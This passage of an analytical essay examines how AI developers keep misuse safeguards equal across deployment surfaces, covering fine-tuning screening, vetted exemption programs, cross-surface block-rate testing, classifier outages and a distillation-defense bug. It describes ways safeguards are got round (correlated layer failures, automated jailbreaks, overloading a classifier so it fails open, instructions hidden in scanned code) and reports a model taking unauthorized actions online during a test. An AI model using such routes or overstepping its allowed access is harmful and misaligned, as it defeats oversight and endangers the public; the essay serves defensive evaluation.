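Review does not catch the five hostile jobs that the agent missed. Passing the audit lowers the chance that a job is hostile from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,000, which is weak reassurance. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of detection, a customer who submitted three hostile jobs would get at least one through 87.5% of the time. A flag on one job should therefore apply to the customer's other jobs, including those that have already passed.

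A provider that adds a second detector has to decide whether to review only the jobs that both detectors flag or every job that either one flags. Suppose the second detector has the same rates as the first and makes independent mistakes. If the provider reviews only the jobs that both flag, reviewers see about 2.5 hostile jobs and one honest one, so they have almost no work but miss three quarters of the attackers. If it reviews every job that either one flags, it catches 7.5 of the ten hostile jobs on average but has to clear about 199 honest ones. The first option may be enough for an ordinary model, but the extra reviews are justified for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

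### Checking the answers and the use

After release, a blocking classifier can stop a harmful answer even when every earlier check has failed, because the customer's training doesn't change the classifier's weights. The provider should run it on all tuned models and never switch it off because a customer's model got a passing score.

Providers' documents leave some doubt about whether safety classifiers keep running on fine-tuned models after deployment. OpenAI says its classifiers for hazardous requests apply to GPT-5 and later models, but customers can tune only older models on its own service. It also says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but the linked explanation covers the test before deployment. In June 2026, Amazon said it "may" run its classifiers on tuned models. A later version for its separate European cloud, from October, no longer mentions tuned models. Google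 Cloud says its content filters work independently of the Gemini models, so they could keep working after tuning, but a customer would have to test this.

A classifier could also be less accurate on a fine-tuned model's answers, because its developer may have trained it on ordinary prose, while customers often tune models to write in codes, forms or a terse house style. The provider should therefore test the classifier on answers in the format that the customer's model produces. If the classifier relies on an activation probe, the provider also has to check that the probe still works on the tuned model.

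Honest customers in sensitive fields will run into false blocks that they can't remove by fine-tuning. A toxicology laboratory, for instance, might tune a model to answer its questions well and then find that the classifier blocks the answers. The provider can vet such customers and grant them narrow exemptions, as it would on other surfaces.

Monitoring may be easier for tuned models than for the general API, because the provider has some idea of what each one is for. If a customer trains a model on insurance claims and then asks it about growing bacteria, the mismatch is easy to notice. On the general API, the same questions might look like a student's homework. The provider can only make this comparison if it keeps a record that links each tuned model to its training job and stated purpose.

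The records may be limited here too. Microsoft keeps only the final result of its safety evaluations, deployable or not deployable, which protects customers' privacy but leaves later investigators little evidence. In its October document, AWS lists the models whose conversations it keeps for up to 30 days to detect abuse. It keeps flagged conversations with most OpenAI models and all conversations with Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The list does not include Claude 3 Haiku, the only Claude model that customers could fine-tune on Bedrock as of November 2025. Extra monitoring of a less capable model may not be worth the loss of privacy, but the decision should account for customers' ability to weaken this model's refusals.

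### How much protection the layers add up to

Each of these controls misses some problems that another might catch. Screening misses harmless data that weakens refusals, but a release test can find the damage. A release test misses subjects its questions don't cover, but a classifier may block harmful answers about them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically use several layers for this reason and test them separately and together.

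Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the best case. Suppose screening misses 50% of hostile jobs, the release test misses 40%, and the classifier misses 10%. If these failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2%

But the failures may not be independent. If the attackers who can get past the classifier can also get past screening and the release test, 10% succeed, five times as many. The first two layers then add no protection against those attackers, although they still save effort by stopping less skilled attackers early.

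There is evidence that layers of safeguards can fail together. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an experiment on GPT-4 in which one attack defeated data screening, added safety data, a test after tuning and classifiers on the answers, all used together. This is a single result on a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and today's classifiers may be better. It is still a strong reason not to estimate the overall failure rate by multiplying the rates for each layer without testing the whole system, especially when several layers use similar software to look for the same signs of harm.

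Safeguards are less likely to fail together if they depend on different things. Someone who can disguise a dataset still has to pass an identity check, and doing both doesn't make a weak model more capable. I would therefore give more weight to choosing which models to offer and which customers to accept than to adding a fourth or fifth program that reads the same text.

To find out how independent the layers are, the provider can send a hostile test job through a closed copy of its service and record which layer stops it. It can then switch that layer off and run the job again, repeating this until every layer has been tested alone or the job gets through. If the job gets through as soon as one layer is off, the provider has been relying on that layer alone for this kind of attack.

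## Giving vetted users and testers reduced safeguards

Developers also weaken a model's safeguards on purpose, because some people can't do legitimate work with all of them active. Biologists are the clearest example. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent most biology and chemistry questions to a less capable model. Anthropic later narrowed the restriction, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and it acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

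A more accurate filter would solve only part of the problem, since the same skill can be used for good or harm. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Its models did better than specialized protein models, and that ability could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Security teams face a similar problem because the first step in fixing a software flaw is also the first step in exploiting it.

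Safety testers need exemptions so they can measure what a model could do if its classifiers failed. In Anthropic's evaluations, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. A tester with access only to this blocked version would learn something about the classifiers but almost nothing about the model's underlying hacking ability.

Exemptions can make the general safeguards stronger. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic argued that people have less reason to look for jailbreaks if they can apply for an exemption. This only works if honest applicants can usually get one without a long wait.

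But every exemption creates another surface, with the same model behind it and fewer safeguards in front. The model's trained refusal remains, though Anthropic noted in the same report that public jailbreaks could defeat the refusals of most models at the time. An impostor on this surface might also get better answers than a jailbreaker would. In Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons, the successful jailbreaks scored about 4.8 points for useful detail, averaged over the eight questions, while a version of the model without safeguards scored about 7.0. (Some of the difference arose because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.)

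### What replaces the classifier

The best-documented set of replacement controls is the one Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4, whose classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), exemptions were for organizations with which the company already had a relationship. Each control stops some attackers and misses others:

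| Control | Anthropic's version in May 2025 | Who could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Staff check that the organization is legitimate and has followed the usage policy | A malicious employee of a real laboratory |
| Security requirements | "Basic security measures" at the organization | A thief who can beat basic measures |
| Limits by capability | Exemption from certain classifier actions only | Someone whose harmful project falls within the exempt subject |
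| Monitoring | Continuing checks on how the customer uses the model | Someone whose questions resemble the laboratory's normal work |
| Watching for leaked keys | Outside firms search for stolen keys on sale, especially those of exempt organizations | A thief who uses a key without selling it |
| Revocation | Anthropic can switch the classifiers back on | Anyone who already has the answers |
| Expiry | None in the published description | Someone whose approved project has ended |

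Limits by project would be narrower than limits by capability, but the provider would need a classifier that can distinguish questions about the approved project from other questions. Without one, a separate key for each project at least lets reviewers compare the questions with the project's stated purpose.

Expiry dates are easy to add to exemptions and would limit the damage from mistakes in the other controls. Staff leave, projects finish and companies change owners, so an approval that was right in January may be wrong by December. If an exemption lapses unless the customer renews it, access can end even if nobody notices the change.

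### Do the controls give equal assurance?

Anthropic's policy at the time required it to show that such controls were as protective as the safeguards they replaced. There was substantial evidence that the classifiers worked. Besides the public challenge, 405 invited red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. The version Anthropic was about to release blocked 99.7% of 10,000 test prompts, made by disguising 25 harmful biology questions in known ways.

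Anthropic listed the obstacles an impostor would face in vetting and judged that misuse of an exemption was "overall unlikely". It published no error rate, no results from fake applications and no measure of how quickly its monitoring would detect a stolen key. The judgment may well be right, since few people who want to make a weapon can pose as an established laboratory. But Anthropic's policy asked it to demonstrate equal assurance, and it has only given a plausible argument for it.

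The theft of keys is also a realistic route, as the contractors who reached Mythos Preview showed.

The argument also gets weaker as a program grows. Tests of a classifier assume that the attacker already has access, so the results don't change when more customers sign up. Vetting works by keeping the group small and trustworthy. If each exempt person has a chance q of misusing the access or losing their key to someone who will, then for N people acting independently

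P(at least one case) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Suppose q is one in 100,000 per year. With 1,000 exempt people, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 1%. With 10,000 it is 9.5%, and with 100,000 it is 63%. The true value of q is unknown, but the risk grows with the number of exempt people, so an assessment from 2025 can't simply carry over to a much larger program. The developer has to offset the added risk with better monitoring or narrower exemptions.

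### How quickly access grew in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. The company instead gave the model to partners in Project Glasswing, under terms that restricted its use to cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among them, along with roughly 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

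In June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organizations access to its Mythos model but declined to name them. They were in industries such as power and healthcare, and brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the model had by then found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the program was useful, though the figure doesn't show how many had been fixed.

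A week later, Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Fable 5 was for everyone and had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Mythos 5 had the same weights, but Glasswing partners could use it with the cyber safeguards lifted.

Security teams outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first reduced safeguards only on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the program's expansion on October 6, 2026, to three levels of access, which also cover Mythos models from version 5.1 onward. Customers on any paid plan can apply, including through linked accounts on cloud platforms. By mid-November, Anthropic was offering its newest model through this program and a similar one for life scientists (*Claude Mythos 5.2*).

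OpenAI has comparable arrangements. It runs a trusted-access program for cybersecurity and the Daybreak program for GPT-6 Astra, and it offers GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers. Its biology program, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for "select institutions" that have service agreements with the company. Applicants have to prove their identity and their authority to apply for their organization, and OpenAI checks whether the research fits the institution's mission.

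| Program | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What remains restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Selected organizations that protect critical software or infrastructure | Mythos models without cyber safeguards | Biology and chemistry, under the June 2026 plan |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Vetted security professionals with a paid account | Fewer cyber blocks on Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models | Depends on the level of access |
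| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Advanced biology capabilities | Cybersecurity, under the June 2026 plan |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber | Vetted customers | A model that finds and exploits security flaws | Requests from network addresses the customer hasn't listed |
| OpenAI's life science program | Selected institutions with service agreements | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services | Research outside the institution's mission |

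### Names that hide the configuration

The name "Mythos 5" doesn't identify which safeguards are off. Anthropic's June announcement first described the planned biology version as Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards, and later as Mythos 5 for biologists. A hospital's security team and a vaccine laboratory could therefore both have "Mythos 5" with different classifiers active on their accounts.

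A model's name is also a poor guide to how dangerous an exemption is. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without its safeguards on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. An exemption on an Opus model can therefore give a user more cyber capability than access to a slightly older Mythos model. Anthropic should vet applicants according to what the model can do without safeguards, regardless of its product line.

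Some customers with reduced blocking classifiers also leave reviewers little logged data to compare across sessions. Anthropic's earlier exception to its 30-day retention rule excluded Mythos models, but for Mythos 5.2, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had a zero data retention agreement can keep it until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready.

Security teams want the zero-retention exception for much the same privacy reasons as banks and law firms, and Anthropic can choose which customers are eligible. But the argument for lifting the classifiers assumed that monitoring would replace them. Until the new system works, a safer rule would let customers have reduced classifiers or zero retention, but not both.

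### Giving people the result without the model

Some users need an unguarded model's output but not direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when someone has direct access to the model and can try to steer it. Since August 2026, enterprise customers have been able to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans their code. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, and a person must approve each fix. For help applying a fix, customers use whichever models they already have access to.

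Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way. A hospital using one of these products could benefit from the model without being vetted, because it would have no way to ask for an attack program.

This seems much safer than direct access, but it is still a surface that attackers could use. A precise description of a flaw in someone else's code would help an attacker. Anthropic says the tool is for code that customers own, so the protection depends on how well ownership is checked, which is hard when so much software is public. An attacker could also hide instructions to the model in the code it scans. The fixed output format limits what the attacker could get back, and a tester should try to get other kinds of output through it.

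### Outside evaluators

Evaluators need the model as the public gets it to find out whether the safeguards work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Fable 5 this way and made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial period. Evaluators also need access with the classifiers off, so that they can find out what the model can do. Before releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave it to several outside groups, including government organizations, which examined cybersecurity, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

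Vetting the evaluator addresses only part of the risk, because the model itself may do something nobody asked for. This happened in the misconfigured test environment that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. On August 4, the UK institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Both organizations had a legitimate reason to use a model without cyber safeguards.

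Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions, which it published on August 31. It asked every organization that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them:

- The test runs in an isolated environment with no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the environment.
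- The partner verifies this configuration before every evaluation. It also has the model look for ways out, under close human supervision, before the real test.
- If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.
- Every prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions. A sentence such as "You have no internet access" is a claim, and the model may draw the wrong conclusions if it turns out to be false.
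- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as they occur. If a run breaks the rules, the monitor ends it and alerts a person.

The check before every evaluation matters because evaluators repeat these tests many times. Suppose a model tries to leave its environment in one run out of 5,000. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (4,999/5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. A partner that watched only the first hundred runs would probably have seen no attempt.

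These conditions fix the specific failures of the summer, and Anthropic says it also follows them internally. It hasn't explained how it will confirm that partners follow them. An access key that works only after the partner submits a passed configuration check would enforce the conditions technically, rather than relying on the partner's promise.

The conditions also didn't cover most users who had Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. Glasswing partners had this version too, and at the end of August Anthropic was still developing practices for them. Anthropic can't just apply the evaluators' rules to these partners, because a company that defends a working network has to let the model reach real systems. For these users, the limits on scope and the monitor that can stop a run have to provide much of the protection that isolation provides in a test.

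### Does vetting favor large institutions?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power over the security industry, because AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. The first Glasswing partners included CrowdStrike and Cisco, which sell security products. A small competitor without access may fall behind even if its work is good.

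In biology, too, requiring a service agreement or an existing relationship excludes independent researchers before anyone considers how risky they are. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects.

Starting with large organizations made sense. Their software reaches billions of people, so fixing one flaw protects many users. A developer can also watch 50 partners more closely than 50,000, and large organizations are more likely to have the security staff needed to meet the requirements.

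But size is a poor measure of trustworthiness. By the earlier calculation, a company that gives exempt accounts to 5,000 employees is a greater risk than a two-person laboratory, unless the company's staff are far more reliable. A developer could limit the number of named users at each organization and ask small applicants for other evidence, such as a reference from a university's biosafety office.

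Access to cyber capabilities has already broadened. Liu says in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic's program is open to vetted individuals, and reports having applied to it and enrolled in OpenAI's. Anthropic is also offering $35 million in credits for work on the security of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anyone can now use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so some defenders no longer need an exemption.

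Wider access is easier to justify in cybersecurity than in biology. Defenders can use the same model to repair flaws before attackers find them, and most software can be patched within days or weeks. A new vaccine takes much longer to develop, and an outbreak can't be undone. It therefore makes sense to give many security professionals a modest exemption while keeping the biology programs small, even though this will shut out some good researchers.

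Better figures would help settle how small the risk of misuse by vetted users is. Anthropic's announcements give the number of Glasswing partners, but not how many organizations applied, how many it refused or how many exemptions it later revoked. The case studies of attacks in its September threat report don't show whether any of the attackers had an exemption. They name Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as the models used, which might suggest that nobody misused Mythos, but vetted users could already get Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic could use its account records to report whether any attacker had an exemption, without identifying any customers.

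## Testing whether surfaces protect equally, and repairing those that do not

To find out whether all surfaces protect equally well, the developer has to send the same requests to every surface in its inventory, under the same conditions, and compare the answers. Checking a single surface can reveal a fault in it, but not whether it protects as well as the others.

### The same prompts everywhere

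The test set needs three kinds of prompts. Plain harmful questions show whether a safeguard is running. Harmful questions disguised with known jailbreak techniques show how well it resists an attack. Harmless questions close to the restricted subject, such as how a vaccine works, show how often it blocks legitimate users. Without the harmless questions, a surface that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

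The tester writes the set of prompts before starting and doesn't reword a prompt because of its result on one surface. Every surface should run the same version of the model. If a cloud platform offers only an older version, the tester should compare the platform with the API running that older version. Otherwise, a difference between the models could look like a difference between the surfaces' safeguards. The tester then repeats the set under each main setting, for example with and without the app's system prompt.

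It's best to test all the surfaces within the same few hours, in random order, because safeguards can change quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the day after Claude Fable 5 launched, its safeguards sent the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model. Within days, Fable 5 answered it normally. Someone who tested the app on the first day and a cloud platform later that week could have mistaken this change for a difference between the two.

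Hundreds of harmful requests from one account also look like misuse. If the provider suspends the account halfway through the test, every later request fails, which inflates the block rate. Spreading the prompts over several ordinary accounts is safer than using an exempt one, since the exemption might turn off the safeguards under test.

For each request, the tester records the answer, which model wrote it, and whether a classifier, a trained refusal or an ordinary error blocked the request. Outsiders can only do this if the safeguard is visible. Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5's answers worse, without telling users, when they seemed to want help developing a frontier language model. An outside tester couldn't have told whether a bad answer came from the safeguard or was just a bad answer. After protests, Anthropic decided to switch these users openly to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

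People or software then grade the answers without information about which surface each came from. Graders will still make mistakes, but this makes them less likely to favor one surface over another. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes a useful grading method based on details that often appeared in the answers of a model without safeguards, such as a particular temperature. Anthropic listed these details for each question. In its automated tests, an answer counted as harmful if it contained at least half as much of this detail as an unguarded answer, so a vague answer scores low even if its tone is alarming.

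The results form a matrix. This hypothetical one comes from 100 plain harmful, 240 disguised and 200 harmless prompts:

| Surface | Plain harmful prompts stopped | Disguised harmful prompts stopped | Harmless prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 100% | 98.3% | 2.0% |
| API, live requests | 100% | 97.9% | 2.0% |
| API, batch requests | 100% | 98.3% | 2.5% |
| Cloud platform | 100% | 92.9% | 4.5% |
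| Contractor platform | 71% | 24.2% | 0% |

The app and the API differ by only one disguised prompt, which could easily be chance. The cloud platform misses 17 disguised prompts, while the app misses four, and it also blocks more than twice as many harmless prompts as the app. A different threshold wouldn't explain both results, because a threshold loose enough to miss more disguised prompts should also block fewer harmless ones. The platform may be running an older classifier.

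On the contractor platform, the classifiers are probably off, and only the model's trained refusals are stopping requests. The last column also suggests this, because a working classifier that wrongly stops 2% of harmless prompts would have only about a 1.8% chance (0.98²⁰⁰) of stopping none of 200. A tester who isn't allowed to send harmful requests to a partner's platform can therefore still use harmless ones to look for signs that the classifiers are off.

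Harmless prompts can also reveal an outdated classifier. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. After a change like this, a surface that still blocks ordinary biology questions is probably running the old version.

### How many prompts are enough

A missing classifier shows up quickly. Suppose a working one stops 98.3% of probe prompts, the rate that Anthropic's release version achieved on one set of jailbreaks. The chance that two different probe prompts both get through is

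0.017 × 0.017 ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

Two prompts getting through in a row is therefore a strong sign that something is wrong. A developer with 30 surfaces could send a pair of prompts to each one every hour. It would run 720 checks a day and get a false alarm about every five days. If it sent a third prompt whenever the first two got through, false alarms would fall to little more than one a year.

This calculation assumes that the prompts fail independently, so sending the same one twice doesn't count. It also assumes that the model would answer if the classifier were missing. If trained refusals stop 80% of the probe prompts, two in a row will get through a surface with no classifier only 4% of the time. The tester can avoid this problem by checking which safeguard stopped each request. Another option is a harmless phrase that the model would repeat but that the developer has set the classifier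 to block, like the test file used to check that antivirus software is running. Blocking the phrase shows that the classifier is connected, but doesn't show that it recognizes real harm.

It takes many more prompts to detect that one classifier is weaker than another. If p₁ and p₂ are the two true block rates, the number of prompts needed on each surface is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

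The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For block rates of 98.3% and 93.1%, n is 235, so about 240 prompts per surface is sensible. With 50 prompts, the stronger surface would fail to block about one and the weaker about three or four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The formula treats the two sets of results as unrelated, but the tester sends the same prompts to both surfaces, so looking only at the prompts where they disagree is more efficient. If the surfaces were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that fails to stop the prompt, and six disagreements would all favor the same surface only 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, of the time. In the best case, where the stronger surface stops everything the weaker one does, about 150 prompts are enough to detect the same difference.

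Comparing many surfaces again raises the risk of false alarms. Nine independent comparisons at the 5% level have about a 37% chance of producing at least one. The developer can use fresh prompts to retest any surface that looks worse before accusing a partner of running a faulty filter.

After n independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1% for the 300 questions in the earlier example.

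Two surfaces with the same block rate can offer very different protection, so whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the surface. At that rate, an attacker who needs 40 answers would have to make about 4,000 requests. Account enforcement would probably stop that on the public API, but on a surface with no logs, the attacker could keep trying.

### Setting the standard before seeing the results

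The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) makes such tests part of a larger argument. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve and describes the safeguards it will use. It then collects evidence that they are sufficient and plans how to keep assessing them after release. Finally, it explains why the evidence and the plan together justify deployment.

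Setting the standard before seeing the results helps when comparing surfaces. A developer that sees the cloud platform's 92.9% before choosing a standard will be tempted to call it close enough, especially if fixing it would delay a launch. That is harder if the developer has already written that no surface may be more than two percentage points below the API. The plan should also name who can suspend a surface that fails, since otherwise the failure may be reported but not fixed.

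### What Anthropic measured in 2025

Anthropic's evidence for its first blocking classifiers included human attacks and automated tests. In its public challenge on chemical weapons, 339 participants got past the first question, and four of them got past all eight. Those four took an estimated 50 hours on average.

Participants' jailbreaks didn't automatically work on new questions. Those who had answered seven needed at least three more hours of active effort for the last one. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automatic grader that rated their answers. A real attacker would have to judge the answers without such a grader, so in this respect the challenge was easier than a real attack. However, some participants probably lost interest before they ran out of ideas, so four in 339 is not the success rate of determined attackers.

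Anthropic also ran several sets of prompts through the classifiers it was about to release. A prompt counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the question or the model's answer:

| Prompts | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to dangerous weapons | 64.6% |
| VCT, a test of practical virology | 72.3% |
| Questions from Anthropic's own trial of attack planning | 100% |
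| 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from earlier bug-bounty testing | 98.3% |

The public tests leave out the most dangerous questions to avoid spreading hazardous information. Anthropic didn't expect to block all the remaining questions, so the two lowest figures aren't failures.

Anthropic had offered outsiders a reward to attack an early version of the classifiers, and the prompts in the last row are the attacks that produced detailed answers. An earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1% of them, and the release version blocked 98.3%. The share that got through fell by about three quarters, from 6.9% to 1.7%.

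This is encouraging, but the comparison may favor the newer system. Attackers look for wordings that beat the system they are attacking, so the prompts that succeed are likely to be harder for that system than for a later version they haven't studied. Anthropic also doesn't say how many prompts the set contains. With 100 prompts, the difference would be about seven misses against two, which could be chance, while with 1,000 it would be conclusive.

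The 10,000 disguised prompts are also weaker evidence than the number suggests, because they are variants of only 25 questions. If the classifier misses one version of a question, it is more likely to miss others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of variants per question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 400 variants each and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the 10,000 prompts are worth only about 480 independent ones. When building a test set for surfaces, it's therefore better to add new questions than more disguises for the same ones.

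### Why a good result on one surface doesn't carry over

The table above contains block rates from 65% to 100% for the same classifiers. A provider that reports 99% on one surface and a partner that reports 70% on another may have identical safeguards but have tested them with different prompts. Anthropic also warns that the difficulty of a jailbreak depends on the question, so a system could be less robust on the questions a particular attacker needs to ask.

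How well an output classifier works also depends on the model whose answers it checks. In the robustness tests, Anthropic used answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which was older than the models Anthropic was about to release. A newer or fine-tuned model may phrase a dangerous answer differently, and an output classifier might miss it.

Even with the same model and classifier, the result depends on how much of the surface's traffic the classifier checks. Let c be the share of requests that reach it, b the block rate on those requests, and r the share that the model's trained refusals stop without it. Then

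block rate for the surface = c × b + (1 − c) × r

If b is 98.3%, r is 20% and the classifier checks 90% of requests, the surface stops only about 90.5% of harmful ones. Protection is weaker still if the unchecked 10% follow a pattern. For example, if the classifier doesn't check batch requests, an attacker who finds this out can send everything in batches and face a block rate of 20%. The matrix needs a separate row for each main setting because an average would hide this gap.

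A red-team result is even harder to transfer between surfaces than a block rate, because attackers use whatever options each surface offers. A team that spends 50 hours typing into a chat app hasn't tested what someone could do by writing the system prompt or fine-tuning the model. A developer can apply the app's result to another surface only if that surface gives attackers no additional options.

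### Newer results from 2026

Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with its own red team and an outside bug bounty before release. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), the company said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak. If successes come at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without one are still consistent with a rate of about one every 333 hours, by the same kind of calculation as for clean tests. Ten people working eight hours a day would reach 333 hours in just over four days.

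The result also depends on who does the testing, as the UK AI Security Institute's quick progress against Fable 5 showed. In commentary on Anthropic's August Risk Report, thezvi writes that the institute seems to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and doubts that even the institute is near the limit of what's possible. Anthropic wants its own red team to find more potential jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. Reaching that goal would be useful, but it wouldn't make the red team as good as the best outside attackers if thezvi is right about the institute.

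Automated attacks are also a concern. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used another model to refine the attacks, without a human expert. It concludes that even the best-tested frontier models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's claim. A universal jailbreak has to work on most questions in a dangerous domain, while an automated attacker can try new wordings for each question. But the difference matters less if the search takes little effort. Someone who can automatically find a new wording for each of 40 questions has roughly what a universal jailbreak would provide, unless monitoring detects the failed attempts. The test set for each surface should therefore include both fixed prompts and automated attacks limited to a set number of attempts, such as 50 per question.

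### When to test again

Anthropic found that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had been misconfigured for several model generations without anyone noticing, according to the August report, as quoted by thezvi. Those filters protect training rather than users, but a misconfigured blocking classifier could go unnoticed in the same way.

The full matrix takes time, and not every change justifies it. This schedule would catch the main problems:

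| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| New model | The full matrix, on every surface that will offer the model |
| New surface or form of access | The full set on that surface and on the API, on the same day |
| Changed flag or configuration | Probe prompts on every surface that uses the setting, and a count of requests with a classifier result |
| Classifier update | Disguised and harmless prompts on every surface, plus any attack the update is meant to stop |
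| Outage | Probe prompts before normal service resumes, and a review of requests answered during the outage |
| No known change | Probe prompts every hour, and the full matrix every few months |

If a gap opens at a random time and the developer tests every 90 days, the gap will last 45 days on average before the next test. That is long enough for someone to ask questions over several weeks, which is the pattern that worries Anthropic most. Sending probe prompts every hour would reduce the average to about half an hour if a classifier were missing, but wouldn't reliably catch a classifier that had only weakened.

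The person who makes a change should not be able to mark its test as passed. An engineer who sets a flag "for internal use only" already believes it affects only internal users, and the test is most useful when that belief is wrong.

### What happens when a classifier is down

Classifiers run on computers that sometimes fail or become overloaded. When this happens, the surrounding software can either return an error for every request (failing closed) or let the model answer without the classifier (failing open).

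A classifier that is running 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If the system fails closed, customers lose the service during those hours, which could be serious for a hospital or a company whose products depend on it. If it fails open, the model stays available but unguarded.

Someone who exploits an outage gets the model's full ability, while jailbreaks often make its answers worse. Nine hours of outage can therefore matter even though, under Anthropic's 2025 estimate, a public universal jailbreak could be available for 36 to 73 days a year. An attacker may also be able to cause an outage by overloading the classifier, if the software skips it whenever it responds too slowly. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, failing closed is therefore the better default, even though it also blocks honest customers during outages.

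During a classifier outage, a weaker model can keep part of the service running, much as Fable 5's blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. But the weaker model has to be safe without that classifier, since switching models doesn't help if both rely on it.

A surface that fails open behaves the same as one that fails closed while the classifier is working, so the developer has to cause an outage on an isolated copy of each surface. The tester stops the classifier, then restarts it and makes it respond too slowly, then cuts the connection to it while the model is halfway through an answer. If the surface returns any text that the classifier hasn't checked, it fails open, even if its documentation says it fails closed.

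### The Fable 5 bug

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, a safeguard called connector text summarization differed between surfaces. This safeguard protects the text that the model writes between tool uses, which reveals some of its reasoning and is therefore valuable to anyone who wants to train a competing model. When a passage has between 50 and 500 tokens, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrites it as a shorter paraphrase.

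A bug made this defense less effective on one surface for a few days after the launch, according to an account on rud.is that draws on the August 2026 Risk Report. The account doesn't identify the surface. It mentions no effect on the classifiers for biological or cyber misuse, so the bug probably didn't directly give anyone new access to dangerous answers.

A few days is still a long time for this kind of attack. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and gets a real improvement on high-risk tasks from them. If each transcript contains 50 exchanges, a campaign as large as Alibaba's at its peak could collect 10,000 transcripts, or 500,000 exchanges, in about four hours. Rud.is doesn't mention anyone exploiting the bug, but a developer can't assume that a short gap is harmless when attackers work at this scale.

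The matrix of block rates would not have revealed the bug, because this defense changes text instead of blocking it. The tester would need to run the same tool-using task on every surface and compare the length of the text between tool calls. If most passages on the API come back shortened and those on another surface don't, the defense isn't working on that other surface. The tester can check any safeguard that alters answers in the same way, by measuring the alteration.

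### Grok's image editing

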